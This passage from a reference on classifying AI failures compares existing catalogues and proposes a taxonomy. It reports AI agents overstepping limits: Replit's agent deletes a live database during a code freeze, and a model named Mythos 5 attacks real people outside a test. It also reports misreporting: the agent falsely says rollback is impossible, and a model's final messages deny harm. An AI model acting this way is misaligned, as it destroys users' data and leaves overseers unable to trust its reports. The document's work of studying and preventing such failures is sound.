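MAST describes behaviour better than it explains it. For example, an agent may repeat a step because it has lost part of the conversation. Annotators can record both as failure modes, but MAST has no equivalent of CWE's chains to show that the loss caused the repetition. Some modes may become rare as models improve, while those caused by the way developers connect the agents may last longer.

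*AgentRx* (Barke and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a collection of 115 failed runs by AI agents, each labelled with its critical step and type of failure. Marking the critical step is closer to root cause mapping because it separates the decisive error from the later errors it caused. However, this still identifies a step in the run, not the flaw in the model or program that made the agent take it.

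### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies statements about risk. Slattery and colleagues (2024) searched for existing taxonomies of AI risks and extracted each risk as originally described. The first version had 777 risks from 43 documents, and by December 2025 it had more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

The AI Risk Repository sorts risks in two ways. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy groups risks into seven subject areas, such as misinformation, privacy and security, and harm to society. The first version had 23 subdomains, and a later update added one for risks from interactions between agents.

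Keeping cause separate from subject is helpful because the same kind of harm can come from an accident or from deliberate misuse. But "AI" is a very general cause. It could mean that the training data were faulty, the model was too weak for the task, or the developer gave it the wrong goal. The causal taxonomy is therefore about as abstract as CWE's Pillars, or more so, and does not identify root causes.

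The counts also differ in meaning from those in the CWE Top 25. In the first version, 51% of the risks had an AI as their cause and 34% had a human. These are shares of the risks described in the source documents, and the repository may include the same risk several times if several documents mention it. A risk can therefore have many entries without ever having occurred. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that a single reviewer did the extraction and coding, so there is no score for agreement between reviewers.

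### One incident under several catalogues

Microsoft's email assistant illustrates how far the catalogues differ. Suppose a company used such an assistant and the attacker obtained confidential emails. Analysts could classify the incident as follows:

| Catalogue | Plausible label |
|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-1427, or CWE-862 (missing authorization) if the assistant let any sender change its memory |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection, with privacy as the attacker's objective |
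| OWASP, language models | Prompt injection, excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure |
| OWASP, agents | Memory and context poisoning, or agent goal hijack |
| Microsoft | Memory poisoning |
| MAST | No clear place, since its modes do not describe attacks |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Security vulnerabilities and attacks, or loss of privacy |

All of these labels could be correct, but someone who combined reports from organisations using different catalogues might conclude that the reports described six different problems. Translating one set of labels into another would not prevent this, because a label such as "sensitive information disclosure" does not include the cause that a CWE entry requires.

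The catalogues mix different kinds of item to different degrees. The table below gives one example of each kind, where the catalogue has a clear one:

| Catalogue | Cause | Attack | Behaviour | Harm or other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE, AI-specific entries | Poorly constructed prompts | None | None | None |
| ATLAS | None | AI model access | None | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 | None | Data poisoning | None | Loss of privacy, as an attacker's objective |
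| OWASP, language models | Improper output handling | Prompt injection | Misinformation | Sensitive information disclosure |
| OWASP, agents | Insecure communication between agents | Agent goal hijack | Rogue agents | Cascading failures |
| Microsoft | Incorrect permissions | Memory poisoning | Hallucinations | Organisational knowledge loss |
| MAST | Loss of conversation history | None | Step repetition | None |
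| MIT AI Risk Repository | Lack of capability or robustness | Cyberattacks | AI pursuing its own goals | Loss of human agency |

Some of these placements are debatable. Loss of conversation history could be a behaviour of the system or a cause of its later mistakes, and misinformation could be what a model produces or the harm it does to people. The name of one subdomain in the MIT repository, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", covers two columns.

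The OWASP lists and Microsoft's taxonomy put every kind of item at the same level, so an analyst who may choose only one has to decide whether the attack, the cause or the result is most important. The NIST report avoids most of this problem because it treats an attack and its objective as separate dimensions. CWE has the clearest rule, which is to classify by cause, but the cause of an AI failure is often still unknown.

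## Building a taxonomy of AI failure modes

Someone who wants to build a catalogue of AI failures can borrow most of the method from CWE. The main steps, in order, are:

1. Decide what counts as one failure, and keep its condition, trigger, behaviour and harm apart.
2. Choose the dimensions.
3. Collect cases and group them upward.
4. Set levels by how many dimensions an entry fixes.
5. Allow chains.
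6. Write mapping rules.
7. Keep a place for cases that fit nothing.
8. Test whether people agree.
9. Publish numbered versions.

An incident from July 2025 shows which steps carry over easily and which do not.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the production database, which by SaaStr's account held live records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback to an earlier one was impossible. He tried a rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*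 (2025).

*Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, from heise online, reports that Replit was using the same database for preview, testing and production, and that the app was a demo containing real data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and promised a postmortem, NDTV reports. The company also began automatically separating development and production databases.

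The agent's reasons are much less clear. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries". A model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so this admission does not establish why the agent deleted the data. Tom's Hardware reports that before Lemkin discovered the deletion, he had complained of lies or half-truths in an apology the agent wrote at his request.

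### Condition, trigger, behaviour and harm

This incident contains at least two failures, and they need different remedies:

| | Deletion | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (what was already true) | Development work and the live site shared a database that the agent could change | The agent could not read Replit's documentation on backups |
| Trigger (what set it off) | Possibly an empty query result | Lemkin's attempt to recover the data |
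| Behaviour (what the system did) | It deleted data during a freeze | It said that a rollback was impossible |
| Harm | The app lost its live data until the rollback | Lemkin nearly gave up on data he could recover |

The most practical unit to classify is the behaviour, described so that someone can check it afterwards in the logs or the state of the system. An incident is too large a unit, and harm is a poor choice because a careless employee or a broken disk can also destroy a database. The condition, trigger and harm are recorded in separate fields.

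*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division to test news reports about AI agents. It turns each report into a claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action and a harm. In its version of the Replit case, the task is to fix a bug, the hazard is a test suite that uses the production database, the action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of the records.

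### What CWE already covers

The agent's access to live data is a good match for MITRE's *CWE-250*, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", because an agent fixing a demo app needs a database to test against but doesn't need the live one. In a note on AI agents, MITRE warns that designers might use components with more privileges than the user intends. MITRE also cautions that the entry's alternate term, "Excessive Agency", may apply to several weaknesses.

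The other two parts of the case are acting against an instruction and misreporting the result. Of the entries in MITRE's AI view, these come closest:

| Entry | Acting against the freeze | Misreporting the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-862, Missing Authorization | Fits the platform, if nothing checked whether the agent was allowed to make changes | Does not fit |
| CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output | Fits loosely, if the command counts as output that broke a security policy | Fits only if the policy requires true statements |
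| CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | Does not fit, because no outside text is known to have changed the agent's instructions | Does not fit |
| CWE-1434, Insecure Setting of Inference Parameters | No evidence | No evidence |

CWE-862 is a useful label for the failed freeze. Lemkin complained that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so his existed only as a request to the model. But the label describes only the missing enforcement, not the agent doing what its user had forbidden. Another CWE entry, "Incorrect Provision of Specified Functionality", is broad enough to include the agent's behavior, but it would also include almost any bug.

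No CWE entry fits misreporting well. CWE-451 covers user interfaces that misrepresent critical information, but it concerns how a product displays information. Replit's screen presumably displayed the agent's message correctly, but the message itself was false.

### Choosing the dimensions

Four dimensions are enough for a first version:

- *Component*: the model, its instructions, its tools, its memory or the surrounding software.
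- *Behaviour*: what the system did, such as acting, refusing or reporting.
- *Property violated*: what the user was entitled to expect, such as control over changes or accurate information.
- *Lifecycle phase*: when the failure appeared, such as testing or everyday use.

Records usually show the phase in which a failure appeared but not the phase that introduced it. The two phases need separate fields, and the second will often stay empty. Each dimension also needs a fixed list of values. Otherwise one editor will write "tools" and another "database access", and nobody can compare their entries.

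Cause is not among the four dimensions. Analysts can record it separately, along with the evidence for it.

People can classify failures along several dimensions with reasonable consistency. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) labels each failure by source, stage, capability and type. Agreement was poor at first, with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the finer labels. In a later check by a second, trained annotator, kappa for failures reported on GitHub was 0.71 for source, 0.69 for stage, 0.67 for capability and 0.65 for type. Two annotators will agree on all four labels less often than on any one of them, so an entry that specifies more dimensions will be harder to apply consistently.

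### Collecting cases and grouping upward

The next step is to describe each failure in a plain sentence before categorizing it. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), AI agents read the record of each failed task and wrote sentences such as "deleted a previously-passing test rather than fixing the bug". The researchers then clustered the sentences and merged near-duplicates, which left 16 candidate failure modes. For Replit, the sentences might be "deleted live data during a code freeze" and "said a rollback was impossible when it was available".

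The choice of sources affects the taxonomy more than the clustering does. Wang and colleagues found 199 incidents that suited their study, including 89 demonstrations by researchers on real products and 72 cases of harm in ordinary use. All but one of the demonstrations involved an attacker, and 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 cases of harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. A taxonomy built from research demonstrations would have many entries for prompt injection and might have none for an agent that deletes the wrong database.

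Incident reports also need checking. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, and sources contradicted another two. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

In the Replit case, it is also unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr's account connects them with the code freeze. The Register quotes him on the warnings just after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created, so "this" in his "not to do this" could refer to the invented data. An analyst would need the original conversation to record which instruction the agent broke.

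### Two levels of sample entries

A new taxonomy can avoid the overlap between CWE's levels by fixing exactly two dimensions for a Class, three for a Base and four for a Variant. The entries below are proposals made for this reference, and their numbers are invented. Each Class fixes a behaviour and a property, and each Base adds a component, which in both cases is the agent's tools.

| Entry | Level | Definition |
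|---|---|---|
| AF-10, Action Contrary to an Instruction | Class | The system does something that an instruction in force forbids, and the person who gave the instruction was entitled to give it |
| AF-11, Forbidden Change Through a Tool | Base | An agent uses a tool to change data, code or settings while such an instruction forbids the change |
| AF-20, False Report About the System's Own Work | Class | The system makes a false statement about what it has done or can do |
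| AF-21, False Report About a Tool | Base | An agent makes a false statement about what one of its tools did or can do |

The two Base entries need more detail, because people will assign cases to them:

| | AF-11 | AF-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | The instruction, and a log or changed file showing the action | The statement, and an independent check that it was false |
| Replit example | Deleting the database during the freeze | Saying that the rollback would not work |
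| Not covered | Damage that no instruction had forbidden | False statements about the outside world |
| Prevention | Block changes outside the model, or require a person's approval | Show the user the tool's own status, and give the agent its documentation |

Neither definition requires the system to have intended anything. Lemkin called the false statement a lie, but Fortune reports that he also considered that the agent might not have known about the recovery options, and AF-21 covers both explanations.

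Some evidence supports the advice under AF-11. In Wang and colleagues' tests, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message restated a rule. When a simulated user had to approve actions, none of the five models tested caused any harm. However, one OpenAI model completed a smaller share of its tasks with approval required (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any defence (94 of 234, or 40%).

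### Chains and mapping rules

The failures in the Replit case do not necessarily form a chain just because excess privilege came before the forbidden change, which came before the false report. The agent's access to live data made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored the freeze. Similarly, the deletion gave Lemkin a reason to ask about recovery but did not make the agent's answer false.

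A workable rule is to link two entries only if removing the earlier one would have prevented the later one. By this rule, the Replit case has no chain. The harm from the deletion came from CWE-250 and AF-11 together, a pattern closer to CWE's composites, and the false report is a separate failure, linked to neither.

The mapping rules should also cover cases with several failures. Wang and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. This makes counting easier, but it leaves the unclear task out of the totals. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), annotators could instead assign several failure modes to one case and, where possible, also marked the step at which the decisive failure emerged. This keeps more information and still lets an analyst count each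 case once.

For the sample entries, the rules might be:

1. Rely on logs and the final state of the system, because an agent's own report may be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one Google model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.
2. Use an existing CWE entry for any ordinary software weakness in the case.
3. Assign every failure mode that the evidence supports, and mark the decisive one.
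4. Choose a Base only if the record identifies the component. Otherwise use the Class.
5. If nothing fits, record whether the list lacks an entry or the report lacks information.

The last rule needs two separate bins. The invention of 4,000 fictional people belongs under "no entry fits", because inventing data is a forbidden change only if someone had forbidden it, and it is not a statement about a tool. If similar cases accumulate, an editor can group them into a new entry. A report that an agent "went rogue", with no further detail, belongs under "not enough information" and should not lead to a new entry.

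### How AI failures differ from code flaws

The shared database in the Replit case resembles a code flaw, because an engineer can find the setting and change it. The agent's decision to delete data came from the model's learned parameters, its instructions and everything it had read in that session, so there is no faulty line or setting to correct.

The same behaviour can also have several causes. Wang and colleagues describe a personal assistant whose user had told it only to suggest deletions. The assistant shortened its record of the conversation, lost the instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. This failure belongs under AF-11 with the Replit deletion. Preserving instructions in memory might have prevented it, but there is no evidence that doing so would have prevented the Replit deletion.

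Code flaws are usually repeatable, but the same agent may fail in one session and not in the next. The failure rate also varies between models. In eight recreated incidents in which an agent had broken an explicit rule, two OpenAI models caused no harm, while models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 23% to 30% of sessions.

Retraining can raise or lower a model's failure rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, caused no harm in five rebuilt incidents that at least four of the earlier models had repeated. But *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training a model on good behaviour in one context can make it misbehave in another where the same behaviour is wrong. An entry should therefore give a failure rate for a named model and setup, and never be marked "fixed" for all of them. It should also give the number of runs, because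 even zero failures in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

### How far researchers can establish causes

Causes in a system's surroundings are the easiest to test. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident offline in two versions. In one, the tests used the production database. In the other, the *matched control*, they used a temporary database, and everything else stayed the same. The researchers estimated the effect of the shared database as:

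```
effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)
```

Agents built on current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that the shared database could cause such a loss, but weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin. In the rebuilt version, the agent destroys the data by running tests, whereas in SaaStr's account it ran destructive commands after seeing empty query results. The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that running a test wouldn't delete a database, which makes the rebuilt version more plausible. The control sessions also measured only lost records, so they cannot show whether an agent with a separate database would have respected the freeze.

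Causes within a session are harder to find. The researchers took 208 harmful sessions from all their rebuilt incidents, went back to the first harmful step in each, and had the same model choose that step again five times. They then changed one thing, such as adding a warning about the hazard or removing pressure from the task, and had the model choose again.

| Result | Sessions |
|---|---|
| At least one change removed most or all of the harm | 118 |
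| The model had seen the hazard and acted anyway, and no change helped | 42 |
| The harmful choice was a rare slip | 14 |
| None of these | 34 |

In 62 of the 118 explained sessions, two or more changes each worked on their own, so a form with room for only one cause would have forced an arbitrary choice in over half of them. The researchers probably missed some weaker causes, because they required confidence intervals that did not overlap. With five repeats of each version, this is possible only if harm falls from five out of five to zero.

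Causes in training are the hardest to establish. The UK AI Security Institute investigated a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during a security test, attempted to attack real people unconnected to the test. The model had described its targets as simulated, so lack of information was an obvious explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation by editing the summary the model was continuing from. Once they had added about four pieces of evidence, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people and was outside the test's scope. But even after 16 such edits, it continued the attack in every simulated run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

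A cause-based label such as "lacked information" would have been incomplete at best, though it would have seemed reasonable. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not settle this without detailed information about the training. Even a well-equipped government institute could therefore only partly identify the cause.

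### Classifying by behaviour or by cause

| User | What classes of behaviour allow | What classes of cause allow |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test for known failures and block them | Choose a repair, if the cause is known |
| Auditor | Check logs and test results without access to the training data | Check whether a company has removed the cause it named |
| Risk analyst | Count recurrences and compare versions of a system | Estimate how many failures one remedy might prevent |

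Classes based on cause are more useful when the causes are known, which is why they suit CWE. A developer who reads "forbidden change through a tool" still has to find out whether the agent forgot the instruction, misunderstood it or never received it. But classes based on cause are harmful if analysts guess which one a failure belongs to, because a company may then pay for the wrong repair.

A failure's root cause, such as "wrong target", may also be a poor predictor of how often the failure recurs. Wang and colleagues found that differences between individual rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while the nine root causes explained 18% and the choice of model 2%.

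For now, behaviour is the better basis for the main classes. Each case can also have one or more causes, with a grade for the evidence:

- *Reported*: a person or company has named the cause.
- *Tested*: removing only this cause made the failure less frequent in repeated runs.
- *Traced to training*: the developer has shown which part of the training produced the behaviour.

The shared database in the Replit case is a tested cause, at least for the rebuilt incident. The missing documentation is only a reported cause of the false statement about the rollback. A developer can search the tested causes to find repairs, and a risk analyst can count behaviours even if no one has explained them.

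### Acceptance tests

A taxonomy should pass some tests before anyone uses its totals. The thresholds below are this reference's proposals, and they should be stricter when more depends on the results.

| Test | Method | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | Two people who did not write the definitions label 200 new cases | Kappa of at least 0.60, or 0.80 if the totals will guide regulation |
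| Agreement on each entry | The same, with at least 20 cases per entry | Kappa of at least 0.50 |
| Coverage | Analysts classify cases that played no part in building the list | No entry fits at most 10% of the well-documented cases |
| Detail | The same cases | A Base or Variant fits at least 70% |
| Use | Editors count the cases under each entry after 500 new cases | At most a third of the Base entries are empty |
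| Prevention | Developers read an entry and propose a safeguard | At least 80% propose one that experts consider relevant |
| Stability | Analysts relabel old cases under a new version | At least 90% keep their label or follow a published replacement |

The figures for overall agreement follow common practice. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a usual standard for strong agreement and notes that many texts use 0.80. The threshold for single entries is lower because the samples are smaller, but it would still be hard to meet. In the Harbor study, only 12 of 18 failure modes reached 0.50, even though the overall kappa was 0.66.

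Labelers can agree well on average even when one category in a taxonomy doesn't work. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), agreement between two people reached a kappa of 0.906. When two language models applied the same taxonomy to a larger sample, they agreed on 71.3% of cases overall but on none in the category for small early errors that spread unnoticed through an answer.

Agreement between human labellers doesn't show that a model will agree with them, so anyone who plans to label with a model has to test it separately. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people who labelled the same 179 items agreed with a kappa of 0.659, but two language models agreed with them hardly better than chance, or worse.

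High agreement also doesn't prove that a label is correct. Two analysts who read the same news story may both record "the agent panicked" as the cause and both be wrong. The matched control is a better test of a causal label than a second reader.

#### Signs of a failing taxonomy

After publication, growth in the "no entry fits" bin is the clearest warning that the list may need new entries. Editors should read a sample of these cases before adding any entries, because the growth may come from a new kind of product or from analysts who have become less willing to force a match. If the bin for missing information is growing instead, the reports need improvement and the list may be fine.

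Disagreement between raters is most informative when it repeatedly involves the same two entries. If raters keep confusing AF-11 with CWE-862, for example, the editors should clarify in the mapping rules that AF-11 describes what the agent did and CWE-862 describes a check that the platform lacked. If this does not help, they should merge the entries or record an overlap.

Unused entries are harder to interpret, as with CWE's unmapped weaknesses. Wang and colleagues attributed one of 199 incidents to the root cause "manipulation", in which someone persuades an agent in conversation, and 82 to "untrusted instruction". Manipulation could become a narrower entry under untrusted instruction, which would keep the distinction but make it less prominent.

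#### Publishing versions

Each version of the taxonomy needs a number, a date and a list of changes. Editors should never reuse an entry's number, and a deprecated entry should point to its replacement. Every label should also record the version the analyst used, because splitting or merging entries can change a ranking even when nothing else has changed. Version information is easier to record from the start. MITRE did not add version numbers and release dates to CWE's older modifications until April 2026, almost twenty years after the first release.

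Records of AI failures should also include the version of the model and of the product around it. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely give the model's version, its instructions or the conversation before the harmful step. Without these details, nobody can tell whether reports of a failure have declined because the model was retrained or because people stopped reporting it.

### The objection that new failures will outrun the list

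A database server accepts a limited set of commands, but an agent with a computer can do almost anything a person can do with one. Each new tool or ability brings new ways to fail. On this view, a list of failure modes will always describe earlier systems, and a company that relies on it will prepare for the wrong problems.

The growth in incidents gives this objection some weight. Wang and colleagues found 13 suitable incidents without an attacker in all of 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. They sorted all 199 of their incidents into 38 classes by setting and root cause, and 14 of those classes contain a single incident. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident would need a new class is therefore about 14 in 199, or 7%, which is probably too low if agents are changing quickly.

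But the same figures suggest that most new incidents will resemble old ones, at least at this level of detail. The rebuilt incidents give more direct evidence: five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% of sessions without the hazard. A developer can therefore learn something about a new model by testing it on old failures. Running the whole collection on one model costs between $0.54 and $47, according to Wang and colleagues, so a company could do this before every release.

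One well-chosen entry in a taxonomy can lead a developer to a safeguard that also works against failures nobody has listed. For example, if an agent has no access to the production database, it can't delete the data there, whether through a mistaken command, a faulty test or an attacker's instruction.

This reply does not cover a severe, first-time failure that no existing safeguard limits, because counting recurrences cannot help with a failure that has not happened before. A system that passes tests for every listed failure may still fail in a new way. Companies and regulators should therefore use such a list to choose tests and safeguards, but should not accept a completed checklist as proof that a system is safe.
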